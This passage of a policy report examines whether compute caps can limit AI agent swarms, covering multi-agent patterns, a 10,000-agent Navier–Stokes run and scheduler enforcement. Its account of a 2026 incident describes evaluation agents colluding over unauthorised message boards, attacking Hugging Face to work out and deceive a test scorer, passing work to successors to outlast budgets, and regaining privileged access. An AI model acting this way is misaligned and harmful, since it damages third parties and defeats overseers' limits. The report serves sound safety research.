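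Even then, the cap may not work for long. At the slower rate of progress in the table, an attack that needs 30 million tokens today would fit into a budget of 10 million after about six months. Under a share cap in a growing system, the budget would grow too, and the attack would fit in less than four months. Epoch AI estimates that openly available models are 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and anyone with enough chips can run open models without a cap.

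A firm limit would also make safety tests more reliable. AISI warns that a test with too small a budget can make a model look less capable than it is. If the operator enforces a maximum, evaluators can test the agent with that amount and know that it can't have more once deployed. They would need to repeat the tests whenever the maximum rose, which under a share cap would happen every time the data centre grew.

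A 1% cap is more likely to matter for a very large plan. If a plan would take people 1,000 years of combined work, and an agent uses 2 billion tokens to do each week of that work, the plan would need about 100 trillion tokens. A process limited to 1% of the data centre, running at the earlier rate of 10 billion tokens a day, would need about 27 years, while the whole data centre could finish in 100 days. Nobody has tested whether the relation between human time and tokens holds for anything so large, and progress in AI would shorten both times.

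A single agent could not use even the 1%. At 100 tokens a second, it would write fewer than 9 million tokens a day, so producing 10 billion a day would take more than a thousand copies writing at once.

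## How much many agents achieve together, and what share of compute they need

One agent's writing speed is limited, so a plan that uses a large share of a data centre has to run on many agents at once. Companies already offered products that ran several agents at once in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents worked on the same task, and Claude Research, which coordinated several copies of Claude 4. A year later, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. The effect of a cap on such a group depends on how the agents divide the work and how much each extra agent adds.

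### Who holds the plan

For most uses, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with a lead agent, called the orchestrator, and a set of workers. Each worker has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and stops after returning its result. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, uses this pattern when it sends workers to search a large codebase.

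The lead agent holds the overall plan but may do little of the computing. If it uses 2 million tokens and its 20 workers use 5 million each, the plan takes 102 million tokens in total, and the lead uses about 2% of them. The operator therefore has to count the workers' tokens toward the lead's cap. Workers may also keep running after a task and take the next one from a shared queue, in which case the operator has to count each worker's total use, not just its use on each task.

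With nested delegation, workers can start workers of their own. If each agent above the bottom level starts ten, and there are three levels below the lead, the group has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. The lead works from the overall aim and the reports that reach it, while agents in the middle plan their own parts. A shared limit for each middle agent and its workers wouldn't limit the total, because the lead could start more branches. The whole tree needs one budget, with each agent giving its workers part of what it has left.

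Agents can also coordinate without a leader by reading from and writing to a shared store, such as a database or a message board. In Anthropic's example, one agent reads academic papers, another searches patents, and each follows up leads that the others post. No agent holds the whole plan, which builds up in the store. If one agent stops, the others carry on. A cap would have to cover all the agents that use the store. Anthropic warns that agents in such groups can keep replying to one another without making progress, and advises developers to set a time limit or another stopping rule. A token budget for the whole group could serve as both that rule and a cap.

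Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a feature of its Antigravity coding tool that combines several of these elements. Named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. Since the user starts the swarm with a command, an operator could attach a budget to that command, whatever the agents later do on the board. Agents launched by different people would have no single command to which an operator could attach a shared budget.

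Coordination also uses some of the budget. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups typically need 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks, because the agents read the same material, send messages and summarise their work for one another. At that rate, a group with 100 million tokens does as much as one agent with 10 to 33 million, though it may finish sooner.

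### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents proved it can. A smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

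OpenAI started the effort on 1 September 2026 with a new internal model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on some easier problems. They split the agents into groups and let them exchange messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

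Nearly 100 agents worked on one of the easier problems, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). After about 50 hours, they solved a version with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. After the groups had explored different approaches, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts.

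The group that found the solution received such prompts and had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents did all of it, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages on average. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so the agents probably did most of their work between messages.

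The definition of a process determines what a cap would have counted. A limit on single agents would have counted each one as a ten-thousandth of the run. A limit on process trees would have counted a whole group together if one program started it, but would have counted different groups separately, because people carried the ideas between them. A limit based on a causal graph would presumably have counted the groups together, since Codex compiled those ideas from the agents' own results.

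### The run's share of OpenAI's compute

The agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 25 million a minute. OpenAI doesn't publish its total inference compute, and its latest public traffic figure predates the run. In October 2025, it reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models (OpenAI, 2025). The agents' output was about 0.4% of that rate.

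The true share could be much lower. Willison (2025) noted in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* that the API had handled 200 million tokens a minute in 2023, so traffic had grown 30-fold in about two years. At that pace, traffic would have grown another fivefold by September 2026, and the run's share would be 0.08%. The API figure also leaves out ChatGPT and all of OpenAI's own research and training.

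Other uncertainties point to a higher share. The 130 billion tokens include only what the agents wrote, while the API figure probably also includes the text that customers send in, which takes less computing per token to process. The internal model may also be larger than the average model on the API. The agents also didn't write at a steady rate, since many joined only after the Euler result. If the Euler work began at the start and nearly all the Navier–Stokes tokens came in the 38 hours after that work ended, the rate in those hours was about 57 million tokens a minute.

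The table shows how much these assumptions matter for a cap on the whole run. The tenfold figure for compute per token is only an illustration, as is the assumption that the API uses a fifth of OpenAI's compute.

| Assumptions | Run's share | 10% cap | 1% cap | 0.1% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API traffic of October 2025, equal compute per token | 0.4% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| The same, with nearly all tokens in the last 38 hours | 0.95% | Allowed | Barely allowed | Blocked |
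| Fivefold growth in traffic | 0.08% | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| October 2025 traffic, ten times the compute per token | 4% | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Fivefold growth, ten times the compute per token, API a fifth of all compute | 0.16% | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

A 10% cap would almost certainly have allowed the run, and a 1% cap probably would have too. A 0.1% cap might or might not have stopped it. If applied to each agent separately, even a 0.1% cap would have been thousands of times too high to restrict the run.

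The answer changes if the cap is a share of one data centre's computing power rather than the whole company's. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 10²³ operations to write 130 billion tokens. At a tenth of full speed, about 3,300 chips, or 3.3% of the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples, would take 88 hours to do this. A 1% cap on that data centre would have blocked the run, while a 1% cap on a company with ten such centres would have allowed it. The run would also have used about 1/300 of Aguirre's absolute limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, so that limit would have allowed it even with a model 100 times larger.

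### Adding agents on a fixed budget

The run doesn't show how much the 10,000 agents added, because nobody gave the same problem and the same total budget to a smaller group. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison on a small scale in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, using either one agent or a team of up to four. Some teams had an orchestrator, some talked as equals, and some did both. In other teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. A single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

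On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but the results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, one agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with an orchestrator 63%, a relative gain of about 81%. The team's agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations in parallel. In a planning task in the game *Minecraft*, one agent succeeded 57% of the time and teams only 17% to 35%. The task required a few steps in a fixed order, and the teams used their budget discussing things that one agent could look up at once.

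Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. On a set of software repairs, where one agent succeeded 52% of the time, every kind of team did worse, though some only slightly. The comparison probably favors the teams, because it matched only the maximum number of rounds, and the teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. These results may not apply to a swarm of 10,000 agents working on an unsolved problem, since the swarm is far larger than a team of four and a single agent's success rate on such a problem is well below 45%.

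*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents and then rose, so going from 8 agents to 16 more than doubled total tokens.

Searching for flaws in software is easier to divide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum and searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents were searching. Within that code, the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token, but both methods found the same flaw in only 12 cases. The swarm kept finding new flaws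 at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, but its size was fixed at 45 agents, so this doesn't show how much more a larger swarm would find.

When agents depend on one another's work, the model they run makes a large difference. Anthropic also had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. As the swarms grew, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged a much smaller share of their changes into the common code. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work. All the games were bad, even when agents merged most of their changes.

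Groups of agents can also make worse decisions when information is divided among them. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%. A cap that forced a plan to be split among separate agents might weaken the plan in the same way, but by less as models improve.

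### Does a swarm add speed or ability?

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that running more agents in parallel mainly helps by solving many problems sooner. In the experiments so far, the gain on harder problems shrinks very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless agents get much better at dividing such problems. Naam cautions that experimental data is limited.

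An example from Naam's earlier work shows how steeply returns can decline. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1, so using ten times as many tokens yields roughly 25% more experiments. But people use tokens for many things besides running experiments, so this isn't a clean measure of what swarms can do.

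*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates one reason extra agents may not help: some steps have to wait for others. A typical simulated task has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Every step builds on one in the layer above, and the deepest steps take ten times as long as the first. If the first step takes one hour, a single agent would need about 3,000 hours for the whole task. The longest chain of steps takes about 94 hours however many agents there are, so no swarm could finish more than about 32 times faster than one agent.

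Chai fitted the simulation to two real searches for better ways to train AI models. In both, the best result came more than 90% of the way down the longest chain. A wide swarm can try many early ideas at once, but it still has to work through the chain to reach the best result.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, think that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. They point to multicellular life and human culture as earlier examples, but these analogies don't show how many agents or how much compute it would take.

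The Navier–Stokes run supports Naam in some respects. OpenAI gives much of the credit to a sudden improvement in its model, and nearly 100 agents were enough to solve the Euler problem. Those agents used 5,000 agent-hours in about 50 hours, less than 1% of the 880,000 that 10,000 agents could use in 88 hours. The larger Navier–Stokes group also had the Euler solution to build on, a better version of the model and help from staff.

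But speed and ability are hard to separate at this scale. A single agent would need about 100 years to work 880,000 hours. Even if it could eventually have found the proof, and the swarm added only speed, nobody would have had the proof in 2026 without the swarm. An agent that wanted to seize control would benefit just as much from doing a century's work in four days.

The value of extra agents also depends on how hard the problem is. If each agent has an independent chance *p* of finding the answer, the chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is

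1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each agent independently has a 30% chance of solving a task, at least one of ten agents will succeed 97% of the time, and another 9,990 agents add less than 3 percentage points. If each agent's chance is 0.1%, ten agents succeed 1% of the time, 100 about 10%, and 10,000 almost always. A test made up of fairly easy tasks will therefore show quickly diminishing returns from adding agents, even if the same number of agents would make the difference between failure and success on a much harder task.

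The formula works only if there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as checking a proof in Lean, and if the agents try different things. Copies of one model often try the same things. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program. OpenAI's staff steered their groups of agents towards different approaches, which may have mattered as much as the number of agents.

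### What a cap would cost

Suppose a group's results grow in proportion to its compute raised to a power *β*. The table shows what share of its results the group would keep if a cap cut its compute.

| Power *β* | After a 10-fold cut | After a 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

If *β* is 0.1, as in Naam's example, a 100-fold cut in compute leaves both harmful and useful swarms with nearly two thirds of their results, so the cap makes little difference to either. If *β* is 1, the cap prevents almost everything a harmful swarm would have done, but also almost everything useful swarms of that size would have produced, including results like the Navier–Stokes proof. A cap does more good than harm only if extra compute helps dangerous plans more than useful ones, if delay hinders dangerous plans more, or if the harm prevented is much worse than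 the benefits lost. No experiment has compared how cutting compute affects the two kinds of plan.

The best argument for a cap here is probably the delay it would cause. If the run used 0.4% of OpenAI's compute, a 0.1% cap would have let the agents do the same work at about a quarter of the speed, in 15 days. Waiting another 11 days for the answer to a 90-year-old question would have done very little harm, while the same delay during an attack could give a security team time to stop it. A limit on total tokens would have been much more harmful to the research. With a budget of 10 billion tokens, the agents would have had to stop after less than a tenth of the work, perhaps without any useful result.

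The cost is modest compared with OpenAI's other spending on computing. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which puts the Navier–Stokes part at about $6.5 million. The real cost may differ, because the internal model has no public price.

Smaller swarms can do both good and harm without coming near any of these caps. The 45 agents that found 266 software flaws used 27 million tokens, about as many as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote in 66 seconds. A company could use the list of flaws to repair its software, or a criminal could use it to break in. A limit on the number of agents would restrict such swarms, but Davenport's figure of perhaps fewer than ten would also have banned the Euler run.

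A company could reduce the drawbacks of a cap by allowing exceptions. OpenAI's mathematicians needed a very large swarm of agents, but the agents worked in isolation, under monitoring, and from a stored copy of the internet. A reviewer could approve a run like that but refuse one of the same size with access to live systems. The cap would then determine only which runs need review, and reviewers would judge those runs by what the agents can reach, as Drexler recommends.

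## Do separately limited agents stay separate? The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI allowed the agents in its Navier–Stokes run to exchange messages. Two months earlier, in July 2026, it had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, each with its own token budget. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the incident as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has identified from its models. The incident is also the closest thing so far to a real test of whether limiting each agent also limits the group.

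Two accounts of the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which a technical report describes more fully. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

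### A test with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

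On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on what became the group's main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained, among other things, to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

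The agents' written reasoning shows that they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked. They had found the answers to their tasks within hours, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them, so they spent most of the next few days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

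### How work outlived a budget

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself to the agent that had started the board. The first agent reasoned that the new one could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings. The new agent then noted that it could skip at least one check because the first agent had already made it.

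Passing work on in this way can take very little extra computation. Suppose a project needs 50 million tokens, each agent has 10 million, and each successor spends 1 million reading its predecessor's notes. The project then takes six agents, compared with five if reading the notes used no tokens. The agents in the Hugging Face incident made their own work resumable by writing notes that nobody had asked for.

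The successor became a coordinator and, during its active periods, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Its share fell from roughly 20% of assignments on the first day to 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took charge of the attack on Hugging Face.

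Most agents didn't need orders to join the attack. The investigators had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 25 had an assignment or a place in a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but the labels suggest that a cap aimed at whichever agent holds the plan would have missed most of the activity.

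Individual budgets even made recruiting easier. Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose. Other volunteers had seen an answer too early and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before agreeing to end its run for the group. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

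Not every agent made that choice. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its score seemed greater than the benefit to the other agents.

### Milestones and wasted effort

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. The clearest example is learning how the scorer worked. An agent stops when it submits its answer, before scoring begins, so a lone agent can't learn from the scoring however large its budget. In a group, one agent can end its own run by submitting, and the others can study the result. One such attempt, with technical help from about half a dozen agents, revealed a detail of how the scorer ran.

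But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. The investigators find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to pause. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Another wrongly predicted when a recurring technical fault would next occur, and persuaded others to rush their experiments. None of the messages corrected the mistaken belief about the scorer that had started the effort.

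### Why the activity fell

The board was busiest on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of its agents stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day.

Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process, rather than the budget limits on single agents, probably killed the runs, though they don't know the cause. Two batches of agents with different start times stopped together, and the investigators saw no agents discussing a moment when many budgets would expire. The attack had also found little that would help trick the scorer, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

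The incident is therefore little evidence that budgets stopped the group, but much smaller budgets might have stopped it. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and many agents ran for several days. Agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the board. The first known message of any kind came about 19 hours after the earliest run in the investigators' data began, so budgets that ran out within a few hours might have ended most runs before the agents found one another. This is the best evidence from the incident for a cap on single agents. But such small budgets would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure the most the models could do.

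On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate evaluation found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain privileged access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had wiped one message board on 6 July, but agents started a new one two days later. The research model had trained while an unauthorised board was available, so it may have learned the habit of using such boards then.

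### The incident under three caps

| What the cap counts | How it would have treated the group | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | As about 1,200 separate processes | Allowed |
| A process tree | As about 1,200 separate trees | Allowed |
| The whole experiment | As part of one large total | Limited, but not necessarily stopped |

No agent needed to exceed its own budget for anything the group did. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents with equal budgets, each had about 0.003% of the experiment's compute, far below any cap in the earlier examples.

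A cap on process trees would not have covered the agents as a group because OpenAI launched them separately. An agent that accepts an assignment from another doesn't become that agent's child in the launch records. The operator could start the tree at the command that launched the experiment, but the cap would then apply to the whole experiment.

A cap on the experiment would have limited what the group could use, but it would also have had to be high enough for the legitimate test. With 30,000 equal budgets, the 1,200 agents on the board would have had 4% of the total. If each of them had ten times the budget of each of the other agents, they would have had about 29%. In both cases, the group could have done everything it did without the experiment exceeding its cap. OpenAI also launched several experiments and says the agents could "pool work and computing power across separate evaluations",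 so the operator would have needed a common limit on all of them.

Counting the group as one process might not have been enough either. OpenAI has not published the budgets, but the investigators describe transcripts of many millions of tokens. If the 1,200 agents each used 10 million tokens over five days on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, they would have needed a little over 200 chips running at a tenth of full speed. That is 0.2% of the 100,000-chip data centre in the earlier examples, so a 1% cap would have allowed the whole group. At 50 million tokens each, the group would have used about 1.1%, just over the cap.

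A cap based on the causal graph would have counted the agents together as they read one another's messages, but only if OpenAI had known about the messages. Some staff had seen an agent using an earlier board in late May, and a security alert on 27 June led responders to another board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of its agents' role in the breach only a week after it happened.

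### OpenAI's explanation and changes

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to pass the test, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It thinks the communication began as a side effect of training. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an official tool, and some of them learned to collaborate without it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common as training went on.

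In one example of the fourth pattern, an agent stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stop safely when a task is broken.

OpenAI has also restricted network access and is moving risky work into stronger sandboxes. It requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all trial-and-error training and all evaluations that use tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

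None of these changes limits the combined compute of a group. The closest is a tool OpenAI is developing to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or task. Such a tool needs much the same records as a cap on whole experiments, but it stops a group because of what it is doing, regardless of its size.

OpenAI also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. If that holds outside the test, the effect is far larger than one would expect from a modest cut in compute.

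### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. They traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the board's activity. The account of who did what is therefore fairly reliable for 7 to 13 July.

It is much less informative about budgets. OpenAI removed some figures, including how much each agent could use, to protect its intellectual property. The main set of transcripts includes only agents that interacted with the board, so it can't show how they differed from the tens of thousands that didn't. The finding about reasoning tokens helps with this comparison, but it comes from OpenAI itself. The investigators' remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run the research model to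 test their explanations.

They also relied on AI agents for most of the analysis because many transcripts were too long and confusing to read by hand. These AI agents produced more than a thousand pages, but they sometimes missed data or invented differences. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents did things.

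### Do models cooperate without being asked?

A second case makes it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was a freak result of one model and a badly flawed test. *More than Independent* (2026) describes reports that agents made about 17,000 edits to part of a public German wiki in May and June 2026, again sharing information in a way their developers hadn't intended. The people who reported it believe the two incidents were unrelated.

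The same paper tests the behaviour in a game. Many copies of one model work on tasks, and some have answers that others need. All of them can write to a shared wiki, but their instructions forbid sharing answers. The copies with answers post them more often after reading what others have posted, and the copies that need answers become less likely to opt out of cheating. Each post therefore makes further posts more likely, which fits how quickly agents joined the real board. A limit on each copy's compute wouldn't interrupt this process unless it stopped the copies before they read the wiki.

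*More than Independent* draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out as the obvious choice. Two strangers who have to meet in a city might both go to the main station. Copies of a model should be unusually good at this because they often make the same choices.

*PROVE* (2026) studies two agents that check each other's work over ten rounds. Each may approve the other's work only after reading a complete log, but the log is thousands of characters long and they can exchange only a thousand. An honest agent must therefore reject everything, and because the work is correct, it repeatedly learns that its verdict was wrong. This gives both agents a reason to approve work without reading the complete log, though nobody has told them to cheat. As with the impossible ExploitGym tasks, the pressure to cheat comes from a rule that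 the agents can't satisfy honestly.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces parts of the incident. When its researchers added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate effectively, the agents contacted others much more often. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" that training for teamwork encourages unwanted coordination. The evidence is crude because a sentence in the instructions is quite different from months of training, and because the agents often considered that they might be in a test.

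Another possible explanation is that the agents came to see themselves as parts of one thing. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post, cites earlier research in which a model's sense of what it was (for example, a single running copy or a whole family of models) shifted easily during a conversation. The post suggests that reading the board could have strengthened the agents' identification with the swarm. The agents did call themselves a "collective", but this doesn't show that a change in identity caused the cooperation, because the word may just have been a convenient way to describe it.

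### Drexler's conditions after the incident

Drexler expects collusion to fail when the participants are numerous and different, have little contact or shared knowledge, and can't build relationships over time. The agents in the July evaluation were numerous but met none of the other conditions. Nearly all ran the same model, and they had similar tasks, stayed in contact for days, and had read the same paper about the test. The incident is therefore consistent with Drexler's argument, but it shows that launching agents separately isn't enough to create the conditions the argument needs.

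Large numbers helped the group, because it could act without all 1,200 agents agreeing. Drexler's reasoning about numbers applies when one defector can spoil a plan, but here defectors had little effect. Some agents refused to take part, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one. Some saw no way to do it, and others thought it wasn't their job. Developers who want to rely on defectors would have to give agents an easy way to report a problem and train them to use it.

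The agents' generosity is a harder problem for Drexler. In the earlier game of two reviewing services, staying silent benefits the services only if they expect to meet again. In this incident, agents near the end of their runs helped others that could never return the help. The investigators saw only a few explicit trades and no free-riding. Drexler's proposal to give agents no memory of earlier rounds wouldn't stop an agent that helps others without expecting anything in return.

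Drexler would also give designers and critics opposing aims. These agents had no such opposition, because they were all trying to pass the same kind of test and one agent's success did not hurt the others. Agents that score points by exposing one another might behave differently, even if they ran the same model.

The investigation shows why Drexler wants critics that differ from the systems they check. The AI agents that analysed the transcripts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, they did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description.

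## Enforcing a cap inside a data centre

To limit a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face, an operator has to count its members' computing use together. The operator can limit computing at four points in a data centre: the operating system on each server, the scheduler that assigns chips to jobs, the software that runs the agents, and the chips themselves. Each point gives the operator different information about what is running.

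### A program and the programs it starts

To an operating system, a process is one running program. GNU's *Limiting Resource Usage*, from the manual of a widely used free software library, describes limits that apply to each process separately. One caps the seconds of processor time a process may use. If the process exceeds that limit, the system sends it a signal that normally ends it. Each limit has a soft value, which the process can raise, and a hard value, which only the system's administrator can raise.

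A new process inherits its parent's limit but starts with no processor time used. If the limit is one hour, a program and the 50 others it starts can use 51 hours in total without any of them exceeding the limit. GNU also lists a limit on how many processes one user can have, but it counts only those that exist at the same moment. A user limited to 100 processes could repeatedly run 100 for an hour and then start another 100.

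Linux, the operating system on most large clusters, has a better tool for this, called control groups. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that each new process starts in its parent's group. Limits on a group cover everything in it and in any groups below it. An administrator can let a user manage a group and divide it into smaller ones, but the user can't move processes out of it, and the limits set above it still apply to everything inside.

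The administrator caps processor time by setting an allowance for each period, which is a tenth of a second by default. On a server with 128 processors, a 1% cap would be 0.128 seconds of processor time in every tenth of a second, or 1.28 processors. The short period rules out long bursts. Linux can also freeze or kill a whole group of processes at once.

Heo also describes dividing processor time by weight, which doesn't cap a group's share. Two busy groups with weights of 100 and 9,900 get 1% and 99% of the processor time, but if the second group is idle, the first can use the whole server.

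A control group covers processes on only one server, so a plan that runs on a hundred servers has at least a hundred unconnected groups. A bigger problem is that most agents do little computing in their own process. An agent's program sends text to a model, which runs on AI chips elsewhere and may be answering thousands of other agents. The operating system attributes that work to the model server. The agent's control group contains only the small program that sends the requests, so even a strict limit on it would barely affect how much computing power the plan uses.

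### Quotas across the data centre

A scheduler has records for many servers. Kubernetes, a widely used system, can limit the total resources, including AI chips, that everything in a namespace requests, as described in its *Resource Quotas*. A namespace is a named section of the cluster, often one team's. Kubernetes rejects any new job that would take the namespace over its quota.

These quotas are absolute amounts, so a share cap would need an extra program to watch the total and update every quota. Changing a quota in Kubernetes also doesn't affect jobs that are already running. If half the chips in the earlier 100,000-chip data centre failed, the share held by a job on 1,000 of the working chips would rise from 1% to 2%, and lowering its quota wouldn't stop it.

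A strict cap can also leave chips idle. Under a 1% cap, if only 40 processes have work to do, at least 60% of the chips sit unused. Schedulers often avoid this by lending spare capacity. In an example from Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas*, which covers job queues for Kubernetes, a team with a quota of nine processors may borrow six more from other teams. An operator could keep some of this flexibility under a 1% cap by giving each team 600 chips and letting it borrow up to 400 more.

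Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, has limits that look more like a cap on process trees. According to *Resource Limits*, published by Slurm's developer, SchedMD, an administrator can limit the size of each job and the total that an account and everything under it use at once. Slurm can also limit a running total in which older use gradually counts for less. A separate feature, fair-share, changes a job's place in the queue but doesn't cap usage.

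The running total needs care. If a group uses *r* chips continuously and its recorded use halves every *h* hours, the record levels off at

*r* × *h* / ln 2

For 1,000 chips and a half-life of one week, that is about 242,000 chip-hours. A limit at this level would let a group use 1,000 chips indefinitely or, if it had been idle, all 100,000 chips for about 2.4 hours.

The job scheduler Slurm applies its limits by cluster, account, user and partition (a section of the cluster). Like any system that tracks usage by owner, it can lump unrelated projects together and split a joint project between its owners. It also counts a model server as a single job, regardless of which agents the server responds to.

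### Budgets that agents hand down

The software that runs an agent can enforce a token budget because each response from the model comes with a token count. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that, without such a budget, kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

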